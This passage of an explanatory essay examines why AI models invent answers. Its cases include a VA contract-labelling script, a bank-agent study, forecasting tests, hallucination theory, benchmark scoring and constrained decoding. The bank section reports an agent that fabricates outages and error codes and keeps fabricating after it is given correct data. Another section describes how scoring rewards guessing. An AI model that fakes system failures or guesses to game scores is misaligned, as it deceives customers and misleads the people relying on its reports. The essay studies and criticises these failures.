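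Lavingia and his colleagues revised the prompt after finding mistakes, but all three of the listed corrections were instructions to mark more contracts as munchable. Lavingia thought somebody at DOGE had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough.

### What the model did with the definition

The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". Several were for internet service at VA offices. The model called this service "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", which repeats a phrase from the prompt and adds almost nothing. In about a third of cases, the model claimed that VA employees could do the work. It also marked many audit contracts as munchable, despite the exemption.

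In one case, the model wrote "not found" in every field but still marked the contract as "munchable". It reasoned that it had no evidence of direct clinical support and assumed the services were administrative. The contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely.

The model was supposed to write "Not found" if it could not find a vendor or a value. But the published portions of the prompt include only three labels for contracts, "munchable", "not munchable" and "N/A", and the last was for modifications to existing contracts. The model therefore had no approved way to mark a contract as uncertain. The prompt that required one SNOMED CT code for every phrase had the same defect, but a missing medical code is easier to notice than a mislabeled contract.

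The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica calls these figures hallucinations, but it traces some of the errors to outdated versions of contracts and others to irrelevant numbers on the page, which makes them misreadings. Neither explanation easily accounts for the same figure appearing about 1,100 times. The correct values were available in USAspending, a public database of federal spending, so the script didn't need a model to find them.

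### What officials did with the list

Lavingia gave the list to VA employees with the munchable contracts at the top. He told ProPublica that the department terminated no contract "without human review" and that its staff later corrected the wrong values. He also said he would never recommend that anyone run his code and act on its output. The VA's press secretary at the time, Pete Kasperowicz, called the exercise a "commonsense precedent" and said that employees carried out several reviews before any decision.

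ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. This doesn't prove that the label caused the cancellations, because DOGE was already pushing the VA to cancel contracts before Lavingia arrived.

Human review protects against bad labels only if reviewers have time to disagree with them. Before Lavingia's script existed, VA employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. Military Times' *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds* (2026) reports the inspector general's finding that officials received an order on 21 February 2025 to review 1,049 contract actions in under 11 hours. Four days later, VA advisers and DOGE representatives told them to go ahead with the terminations, although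 some reviews were unfinished.

The inspector general also found that contracting officials generally followed federal rules and that the number of proposed terminations fell as the reviews continued, so the reviewers evidently rejected some. Two senators had asked for the investigation after ProPublica's report, partly because of the use of algorithms, but Military Times reports no finding about the script itself.

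In May 2025, the VA told Congress that it had terminated contracts worth $120.9 billion. It listed one of them at more than $21 billion, though that contract was worth about $74 million. Officials blamed a faulty dashboard and employees who did not know contracting terms. Nothing connects these errors to Lavingia's model, but they show how easily a stored number can end up in an official report without anyone checking it against the contract.

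The VA said in September 2026 that the cancellations had saved more than $1 billion and had "no negative impact whatsoever" on care. The inspector general put the full value of the terminated contracts at about $1.1 billion, but that figure includes money the VA had already paid and is not an estimate of savings.

### An agent with no honest answer left

Lavingia's prompt gave the model no usable definition. In *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), AI researchers at J.P. Morgan, studied agents whose rules allowed no honest reply. They tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in the role of a bank employee.

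The agent had to help a customer who wanted billing information, but the software around it blocked every permitted route to that information. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers added instructions in stages, and each later stage removed another honest option. They used pattern matching and language-model classifiers to find replies in which the agent made up a system failure.

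| What the agent could still do | Turns | Turns with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal data, drop its role or redirect the customer | 360 | 0 |
| The same, but without revealing data | 60 | 0 |
| Cite policy or take back earlier claims, but not drop its role | 240 | 14 |
| None of these | 240 | 71 |

The agent took honest ways out as long as it had them, even when that meant breaking a rule. In the first 360 turns, it revealed data 62 times and dropped its assigned role 26 times. The last two rows come from eight long sessions. The agent fabricated something in six of those sessions, starting between turns 11 and 32.

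Rodríguez and colleagues say fabrication was 3.8 times as frequent under the strictest of these conditions as under the one before it. However, they averaged one rate over all four sessions and the other over only the three sessions with fabrications. Calculating both rates the same way gives about a fivefold increase.

The counts also depend on what the researchers considered a fabrication. In the second row, the agent cited "audit restrictions" that appeared nowhere in its instructions, but the researchers recorded no fabrications. They counted the same excuse as a fabrication at the next stage.

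### The invented error codes

The agent was told only that the customer's records were loading. In one session, it reported a slow hand-off between the main records system and a billing module, although neither the module nor the hand-off existed. In another, it made up a scheme for classifying incidents, with "status-safe, detail-restricted" modes and a screen label reading "PARTIAL VALIDATION". A customer could not have known that the bank had never used this scheme.

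The error codes were less spontaneous because, under the strictest conditions, the researchers gave the agent a mock screen with cut-off error messages, which it completed. It told the customer about an "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout" and a 30-second limit. On the web, status code 502 means "Bad Gateway", and the code for a gateway timeout is 504.

The paper is unclear about who made that mistake. One passage gives the fragment on the screen as "ERROR 502: Gateway Ti...", which would mean that the researchers planted the mismatch. Another gives it as "ERROR 50...", which would mean that the model chose the wrong code.

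Once the agent had started fabricating, it also persisted after being given correct information. Rodríguez and colleagues gave it the customer's true balance partway through a conversation. When they did this before any fabrication, the agent used the figure. After one fabricated reply, it acknowledged the figure but kept claiming there were system problems. After two or more, it ignored the figure and kept fabricating. The pattern is suggestive, but it is based on six conversations, one for each combination of timing and pressure.

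A likely reason is that the agent predicts each reply from text that includes its earlier replies. Once the conversation contains three mentions of a stuck billing module, a fourth is a more likely continuation than a correct balance. The researchers suspect that training models to be consistent makes this worse. They also expect, plausibly but without having tested it, that later agents in a chain would treat the fabricated failure as a fact and elaborate on it.

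### How much the bank study proves

The instructions gave the agent some encouragement to fabricate. An early stage allowed "plausible explanations", the next hinted at the kind of excuse the researchers were looking for, and the strictest conditions included examples. These hints produced no fabrications while honest options remained, so they are not the whole cause. But the paper's word "spontaneous" overstates how unprompted the fabrications were under the strictest conditions.

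GPT-4o is also old by now, and the long sessions had 60 turns, more than most customers would tolerate. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge both limits but argue that ordinary safety rules combined with a routine outage could put a real agent in the same position. This is a fair concern, though nobody has yet measured how often it happens.

The incident that prompted the study is harder to interpret. During an earlier test, a user told a GPT-4o bank agent that "the LLM connection will die" unless it gave him the information. The chat then showed three Python error messages in a row. When the user offered to provide the required password, the agent continued normally. Rodríguez and colleagues say that the system had no such errors and that the model was playing dead.

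The errors could have been real. They have the same format as errors from a common Python tool for retrying failed requests, and the researchers report that Microsoft's content filter blocked some of their experimental prompts as attempted jailbreaks. A threatening message might have set off a similar filter. But the memory address in each printed message contains the letter "w", whereas real addresses use only digits and the letters a to f. The system's logs would show whether the errors were real, but confidentiality rules prevent the researchers from releasing their data, and the apparent crash never recurred in the controlled tests.

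When Rodríguez and colleagues tried the setup in five divisions of the bank, only the compliance agent did not fabricate under moderate pressure. Its formal role let it truthfully say "I am not authorised to comment". This may be the most useful result, because a bank could easily allow every agent to say something like that.

### When a panel of numbers prompts an answer

The bank agent fabricated when it could not give the customer what he wanted. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) studied agents that often answered when they could have declined. He asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline. The search tool could not return information about the future, so Aggarwal treated declining as correct and counted any answer as a commitment.

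Every condition used the same 40 cases, half ending in a rise and half in a fall. The conditions differed only in the information shown with the question. The full panel contained technical indicators, which traders calculate from past prices and trading volumes.

| Shown with the question | Models that answered |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different company | 3.5% |

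A panel for the wrong company is visibly wrong, so the last row cannot show whether the truth of the numbers affects the models' behavior. Aggarwal tested this separately on 24 asset-date combinations. He replaced the true figures with the same asset's figures from an earlier date and made them consistent with one another so that the models could not detect the substitution.

| Shown with the question | Models that answered |
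|---|---|
| Price, recent change and two indicators | 24.5% |
| Full panel, all figures true | 37.6% |
| Full panel, indicators from another date | 38.3% |
| Full panel, every figure from another date | 36.8% |

The false panel worked as well as the true one. This comparison uses the true panel's 37.6% from the same experiment, not the 54.0% from the larger one. Adding more numbers, true or false, raised the rate by 12 to 14 points from 24.5%. The paper sometimes calls the 24.5% condition "no panel", but that condition already included a price and two indicators.

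Three Claude models account for nearly all of the average effect. They answered 1.4% of the time with the small panel and 40.3% with the full one, true or false. Three other models answered almost every time in all conditions, and four never did. One of those four, Qwen3.7-plus, mostly produced output that the scoring program could not read, so it may not have been declining to answer.

One objection is that answering "52%" is hardly reckless, since a client who hears it learns roughly the truth. Most of the commitments were of this kind, and only 7.5% of responses to the full panel in the first experiment gave a probability at least 15 points away from 50%.

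The models' answers were still worse than always saying 50%, according to the usual measure, the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and the models scored 0.281 with the full panel. They tended to follow recent price trends, which had no predictive value in the period tested, so they might have scored better in another period. The more lasting problem is that a program waiting for an answer may place the trade whether or not the forecast is any good.

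### Making the model label the question first

A label can also improve the next step. When Aggarwal told the models to classify each question as knowable or not before acting, they labelled 90% of the full-panel questions unknowable. Across the questions with a full panel and those with none, they answered only 4 of the 910 they had labelled unknowable. The instruction cut the overall rate of answering with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of the same length to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%, so the classification accounted for most of the drop.

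Aggarwal also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to decline unknowable questions, using 540 made-up cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. In some cases an impressive panel didn't help answer the question, and in others the panel settled it, so the model could not succeed by refusing whenever it saw a panel. On the original 40 cases, the trained model never answered an unknowable question. It answered all the matched questions that the panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. With only 40 cases, its true failure rate could be as high as 9%.

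The training worked when the model could reason before deciding, but often failed when the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability. With that prompt, the model tended to request a pointless web search instead of declining, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99% to 46–78%, depending on the training run. In one run with a slightly smaller training set, the model gave a probability for all 48 unknowable cryptocurrency and weather questions.

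Aggarwal could not fully separate the effects of the format and the questions, since both changed. If the format is the cause, agents are at particular risk because they often have to fill in fixed fields with no space for reasoning.

### What a lookup could have caught

Several of these errors concern things that somebody keeps a record of. The table shows where a program could have checked each claim.

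| Claim | Where to check it | What the check would show |
|---|---|---|
| A contract is worth $34 million | USAspending | The correct value |
| "ERROR 502: Gateway Timeout" | The public list of web status codes | 502 means something else |
| A billing module is stuck | The bank's own system records | No such module |
| A share's indicators on a given date | Past market data | The figures belong to another date |
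| A contract is "munchable" | Nowhere | – |

Checking the contract values would have been easy and would have eliminated the error. The bank's records would also have exposed the billing module, but customers cannot see them. The list of status codes can show that the agent misdescribed 502, but not whether any error occurred.

Checking the market data would expose the false panel, but it would not fix the decision. The true panel made the models just as willing to answer, and no database contains the closing price ten days ahead.

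DOGE could have drawn up a list of permitted labels for "munchable", but checking against it would not have caught the mislabeled ceiling-lift contract, because that label would have been on the list. Catching the mistake required reading the contract. It describes the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients", and the prompt exempted the maintenance of critical medical equipment.

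## Why models invent an answer instead of declining

The prompt gave the model that sorted the veterans' contracts no option for reporting uncertainty. But models also invent codes, packages and diseases when they are free to decline, so the prompt is only part of the explanation.

### A format is easier to learn than a list

Biologists name species in a rigid format that is the same all over the world. Even a newly coined name therefore looks right at a glance, as HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* points out, and both models and people can mistake it for a real one. (HZI is a German centre for infection research.)

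Every real name a model reads in training is another example of the format, so the model learns the format quickly. But one real name doesn't indicate whether another name is real, so the model has to learn the names one by one. A large register has hundreds of thousands of them.

A model could calculate the check digit of a SNOMED CT identifier, yet the models that Born and colleagues tested got it wrong in nearly all of their invented codes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes errors of this kind to poor models, meaning models that cannot represent a rule or have not fitted it well.

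"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives the example of counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". The model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word has only one. Models read text in fragments (here D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A reasoning model could perhaps work out a check digit in the same way. This would not help it remember the rest of the identifier, but it would let its invented codes pass the simplest test for catching them.

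### Facts that appear only once

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a base model that predicts text well must state some falsehoods, even if every document in its training data is true. The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. The number that SNOMED International gave to a particular disease is similarly arbitrary.

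Suppose the training data consist of a million documents, each stating one fact, such as what somebody ate for lunch, and 200,000 of the facts appear in only one document. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further documents from the same source will state a fact missing from the training data. A model that predicts text well must therefore assign about 20% of its probability to statements that are not in the training data. The training data don't show which of these statements are true, and far more of them are false than true. Almost all of that probability therefore goes to falsehoods, so the model makes something up about 20% of the time.

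The number of facts that appear once in the training data only helps to estimate how much the data leave out. These facts are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong, since it may well remember them.

The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99% over the possible sets of training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7 ÷ √(number of documents)

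Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. The last term matters only for small collections. With a million documents it subtracts 0.7 percentage points, but with a thousand it would subtract 22, which is more than the 20% in the example, so we could conclude nothing from that figure.

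A base model rarely declines to answer because it imitates documents, and, as Kalai and Vempala remark, writers seldom stop partway through a text to admit that they have no idea. For example, a web page that begins "The code for foot drop is" nearly always goes on to give a code.

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that tend to appear more than once in its training data. Scholarly references are one example, since a paper's title also appears in indexes, on university websites and on its authors' CVs. Published codes, or at least the common ones, should also appear repeatedly. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because their capacity is limited and their parameters have to store much more than titles. The same could be true of codes. Developers also delete duplicate documents from training data, which may make some repeated facts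 rare.

### Recognising a valid answer and writing one

The 2023 proof covers only a model that writes without a prompt. Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". They did so by comparing how well a model writes valid statements with how well it recognises them.

In the recognition task, half of the statements come from valid text and half are random errors that look plausible. Any language model can do this task if somebody reads off the probability that it gives each statement. If there are E possible errors, a statement counts as accepted when its probability is above 1/E. For a model without prompts, the result is:

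error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in recognition − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their total probability in real text. It is small for a calibrated model.

The proof follows from the two ways recognition can fail. If the model accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/E and will sometimes write it. The model can also reject valid statements. Suppose the statements it rejects make up 10% of real text. A calibrated model then also gives rejected statements about 10% of its own probability. Each valid statement among them has a probability of at most 1/E, so together they account for at most V/E, and the rest of that 10% falls on errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid statements and errors each count for half of the recognition task.

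A request for a code usually has two valid replies, the right code and "I don't know", but there may be millions of plausible wrong codes. The ratio of valid replies to errors, V/E, is then close to zero, so a calibrated base model that misjudges 10% of the statements in the recognition task will give a wrong code at least about 20% of the time. A yes-or-no question has only one possible error, so V/E is at least 1 and the formula gives no useful lower limit on the error rate.

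Lee and Lindsey's test loosely fits this argument, since one would expect models that are bad at spotting fake diagnosis codes to write them too. But the theorem does not strictly apply, because they questioned the models in words and did not measure the probabilities the models assigned.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues again derive a minimum error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in training. They use birthdays, where each question has 364 wrong answers. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear only once, a calibrated base model will give a wrong date at least 18% of the time. They also show that a calibrated model could keep its errors to about 20% under the same conditions, so the minimum could not be much higher.

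Kalai asked DeepSeek-V3 for his own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew the date. It answered in all three attempts, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in the autumn. This spread is what one would expect from a model that has learned the format of a birthday but nothing about Kalai's. Invented SNOMED CT codes vary in the same way, whereas many invented package names recur because ordinary naming habits make some guesses much more likely than others.

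### Objections to the statistical account

*Innovation* (2026), a later study in the same framework as the 2023 proof, points out that the framework defines a fact solely as a statement contained in the source of the training data. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia.

Under this definition, a withdrawn code that still appears all over the internet counts as a fact, while a valid code that the issuing body added last month counts as a hallucination. The framework therefore cannot explain the inactive codes in the SNOMED CT study. The 2025 version allows any set of plausible statements to count as errors, so a register could be used to decide which codes are valid, but that version still assumes that the training text contains no errors.

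The 2023 proof also doesn't account for how the prompt affects hallucination. Kalai and Vempala mention a text that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. They expect prompts unlike the training data to cause more hallucinations than the minimum in their proof. The behavior of the models that accepted made-up laboratory tests is consistent with this.

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, contrary to several other writers. A program that used a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their theorem implies that this program would be badly calibrated, meaning that it would imitate ordinary text poorly, but a hospital doesn't need its coding software to do that.

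Kalai and colleagues also cite proofs that a model which generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones. This trade-off matters for a model that writes essays, but much less for identifiers, because a code that is not in the register is never valid, so an agent gains nothing by generalising to codes outside it.

A more serious limit is that the theorems concern base models, while nearly all the models that invented codes and package names in the studies above had also gone through post-training. Post-training seems to make models less calibrated. On multiple-choice questions, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. The theorems may explain why models start guessing, but another explanation is needed for why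 they continue after post-training.

### What test scores reward

Kalai and colleagues blame the way people test models. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard, scored sets of questions or tasks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores lower than declining. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores 0.

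On a test with 100 questions about codes, a model that answers 60 correctly and declines the other 40 would score 60. A model that answers the same 60 correctly and guesses the rest, getting 4 right and 36 wrong, would score 64 and rank higher, despite writing 36 false codes.

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target, t, in the instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

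p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. The table shows what an answer is worth when the model has a 60% chance of being right.

| Confidence target | Deduction for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Decline |

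The paper lists a deduction of 2 for the target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a deduction of 3, the guessing model in the example would score −44, while the model that declined would still score 60.

Benchmarks for language models rarely deduct marks for wrong answers, though some school examinations have, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but may still score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer with invented details. They want confidence targets added to these main benchmarks because another specialised hallucination test would have little influence by comparison.

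Giving a model a search tool does not remove the incentive to guess, because when the search finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as declining.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only what a model should do to get the highest score. Kalai and colleagues do not measure how strongly developers train their models for these scores. Three of the four work for OpenAI, which has an interest in attributing the problem to the field's tests rather than its own products. HZI instead points to training on human feedback, which rewards answers that sound helpful and confident. The explanations are compatible, since the tests and the feedback both reward a confident guess more than an honest refusal.

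### What happens inside a model

A model can decline at the right moment only if it has an internal signal that it lacks the knowledge. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a signal in three small open models (two versions of Google's Gemma 2 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1).

The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong. They then examined the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the end of each name. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks this state down into features, which are patterns that often correspond to one recognisable thing.

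Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown names, whatever the type of entity. One feature in the smallest model responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As expected, the features for unknown names were more active on these songs.

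Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect behaviour by changing them in the post-trained chat version of the model. The table shows the results for the smallest model.

| Change to the model | What followed |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the feature for unknown names | The model declined almost every question about unknown entities, and also declined one about a famous basketball player |
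| Strengthen the feature for known names | It declined slightly less often, and it invented details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe |
| Remove the feature for unknown names | It declined much less often |

The researchers had found these features in the base model, so post-training seems to teach the model to decline by using a recognition signal that is already there. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The researchers added a pattern about twice as large as the model's normal state, so the results show that the features can have these effects, but not how strong the effects are in ordinary use.

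The same features affect how the model retrieves facts. Components called attention heads carry details from the name to the place where the answer begins. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for unknown names, these heads drew less on the name, even when the model knew the entity. Strengthening the feature for known names had the opposite effect.

What the model said about itself did not reliably reflect the signal. When the researchers asked the smallest model whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. An agent's claim to be certain of a code is therefore weak evidence. The internal state may be more informative. In another small Gemma model, a feature linked to undisclosed information helped separate right answers from wrong ones before the model gave them. It scored 73 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

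Ferrando and colleagues did not test codes, but their findings suggest one way a model might invent them. A model can recognise a name without knowing everything about it, and an entity could count as known in their study on the basis of two details. A current model surely recognises "MCV", a routine blood measurement. If that recognition keeps it from declining, it will write an identifier even if it never learned the right one.

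This cannot be the whole explanation, because the models that Omar and colleagues tested also elaborated on medical terms the researchers had just made up, which should have looked unfamiliar. Either the signal that a term is unfamiliar failed for plausible medical names, or it was too weak to override a question worded as if the term were real.

### Does rarity explain the invented SNOMED CT codes?

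If invented codes come from gaps in the training data, models should invent them more often for rare concepts. To test this, Born and colleagues used their company's software to label 100,000 discharge summaries and counted how often each concept appeared. They then compared these counts with how often the models invented a code for each concept when the models already had the phrases.

The models invented slightly more codes for rarer concepts, but the correlation with concept frequency was only −0.04, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one. Concept frequency accounts for about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the phrase itself made no detectable difference, so the models were about as likely to invent a code for a common wording as for a one-off misspelling.

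Specificity mattered a little more. The models invented more codes for concepts lower in SNOMED CT's hierarchy, which runs from general to specific. The correlation was 0.09 on average and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so specificity accounted for about 0.8% and 1.4% of the variation. Born and colleagues think general codes probably appear more often in training data. They also describe Sonnet as the smallest of the three models, which would fit the idea of limited capacity.

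The frequency result does not necessarily contradict the rarity account, because that account concerns how often a model has read a concept together with its identifier. Doctors normally write "MCV" in discharge summaries without the SNOMED CT identifier, so a model may have read the abbreviation very often and the identifier rarely.

The phrases that led to the most invented codes were mostly routine blood-test abbreviations, which fits this explanation. GPT-5.2's tendency to answer with LOINC codes also fits, because texts that give a code for a blood test probably use LOINC more often than SNOMED CT.

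The study's measure of frequency also made a strong correlation unlikely. About half of the concepts in its labelled summaries appear no more than twice, so the invention rate for each depends on very few answers. If a model gains most from the first few times it reads a code, a linear correlation will largely miss the effect, because a few very common concepts dominate the calculation.

Soroush and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much better on the billing codes that hospitals use most. How often a code appears in hospital records may predict how often it appears in training data better for billing codes than for SNOMED CT identifiers, perhaps because people publish lists of common billing codes more often than lists of SNOMED CT identifiers.

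A proper test would need an open model whose training text is public, so that researchers could count how often each term appears near its identifier and see whether the model invents fewer codes as the count rises. The SNOMED CT figures rule out only the simpler idea that models mainly invent codes for conditions doctors seldom write about.

### How often current models guess

Some newer tests do penalise guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. A right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses a point and declining scores zero, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. The total ranges from −100 to 100. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, the first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law and software engineering.

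The test also reports a hallucination rate, unusually defined as the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly. It measures how often a model answers instead of declining when it does not know. A model that always answers has a rate of 100% even if it is right nine times out of ten.

In November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points. It answered 53% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 88%, so it guessed almost every time it did not know the answer. When the test launched, the lowest hallucination rate had been 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

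The best models now decline far more often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revision from October 2026, ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first, with a score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and declined or only partly answered the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it answered 22% wrongly, which is about two thirds of the questions it did not answer correctly.

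Which of the two models is better depends on the size of the deduction for a wrong answer. The next table shows their scores recalculated with different deductions. These scores could be a few points off because the published figures are rounded. Either model might also decline more often if the instructions announced a larger deduction.

| Deduction for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
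|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank Fable first. For an agent that files codes without review, the last row is probably the more relevant one.

Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%, lower than that of Gemini 4 Carbon, which Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes as the model least likely to hallucinate. A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed on the older version of the test was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

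The revision removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable. But that can hardly explain a fall from 88% to 11% between Google's leading models. Their share of right answers rose much less, from 53% to about 59%, although it would have risen more if the questions had not become harder. Developers can evidently train models to decline, as one would expect if the earlier guessing came from incentives and not from an unavoidable property of language models.

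These rates may not carry over to codes. Artificial Analysis reports results by field, not by whether the answer is an identifier. The models were also free to decline in their own words, which a form may not allow.

A test called HalluHard gave worse results with somewhat older models. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that researchers in Switzerland and Germany held short conversations with models about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

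HalluHard checks separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. On the research questions, web search cut Opus 4.5's rate of citing nonexistent sources from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of making claims the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%.

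## Limiting an agent to values on a list

Web search makes invented sources rarer but does not eliminate them. For identifiers, developers can do better by limiting the agent's output to values on a list, which can guarantee that a label exists but not that it is correct.

### An experiment with factory tools

*Template-as-Ontology* (Chethan, 2026) tested constrained output on simulated factories. A model answered engineers' questions using twelve tools that queried the factory's database. For most of the tools, the model had to enter an identifier, such as S4 for the bonding station.

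Chethan, who works at Siemens, wrote twelve questions and adapted each to six industries, for a total of 72. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model answered each question twice, once limited to a list of permitted identifiers and once with fields that accepted any text.

| Outcome | With the list | Without the list |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 0 | 31 (43%) |
| Empty result | 0 | 27 (38%) |
| Correct result | 72 (100%) | 14 (19%) |

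Chethan sorted the 31 invented identifiers by kind.

| Kind | Number | Example | Real identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible synonym | 18 | `Bonding-Station` | `S4` |
| Generic factory name | 9 | `Line-1` | – |
| False code | 4 | `BOND-VOID-002` | `BND-VOID-001` |

The synonyms show that the model often identified the station the engineer meant and lacked only its code. The false codes look more like the invented diagnosis codes, with a convincing format but the wrong content.

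Without the list, however, the model had no way to work out identifiers such as S4. The 43% therefore shows what one model does without the necessary information, not how often it would invent an identifier when the correct one was available. The list both supplied the identifiers and blocked any other value, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A third condition, with the list in the prompt but any text allowed, might have done nearly as well.

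The 14 correct results support this reading. Eleven came from tools that need no identifier, and in the other three the model reused an identifier from earlier in the same conversation.

The count of 31 calls with invented identifiers may also be too low. Chethan first defines an empty result as a valid query that found no data, but later attributes all 27 empty results to invented identifiers. If the later explanation is right, the model invented an identifier in 58 of the 72 calls (81%). The model treated the empty results as a sign that no data were available, so an engineer might conclude that a station had no defects.

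The 72 correct results also call for some caution, because the list for stations, as Chethan describes it, contained only the codes S1 to S6. That doesn't explain how the model knew that S4 was the bonding station. The station names may have appeared elsewhere in the tool's description, or "correct" may mean only that the query returned data.

The software checks each value against the list before it runs the tool, so the result would be zero for any model and is not really an experimental finding.

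### How the program removes wrong continuations

Other systems intervene earlier, while the model is still writing. Suppose a form accepts only five ICD-10-CM codes:

- I50.21, acute systolic heart failure
- I50.22, chronic systolic heart failure
- I50.31, acute diastolic heart failure
- J18.9, pneumonia
- J45.901, asthma with an acute attack

Suppose also that the model writes one character at a time. Before writing each one, it assigns a probability to every possible next character. The program sets the probability to zero for each character that cannot lead to a listed code, then scales up the remaining probabilities so they total 100%.

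| Written so far | Characters the program allows next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | I or J |
| I | 5 |
| I5 | 0 |
| I50 | . |
| I50. | 2 or 3 |
| I50.2 | 1 or 2 |
| I50.21 | None, because the code is complete |

The model makes only three real choices on the way to I50.21, and the list settles the rest.

Now suppose the patient has acute systolic heart failure on top of the chronic kind. The code for that is I50.23, which is real but not on this list. After "I50.2", the model gives the digit 3 a probability of 90%, 1 a probability of 6% and 2 a probability of 4%. The program removes the 3 and scales the others up to 60% and 40%. The model will then probably write I50.21, and the output won't show that the final digit originally had a probability of only 6%.

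### Package names

*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Python packages. Its program monitors everything the model writes but intervenes only after `pip install`, so it leaves explanations and ordinary code unchanged. It then checks each fragment of text character by character before the model writes it, and allows only those that can lead to one of 706,618 names from PyPI.

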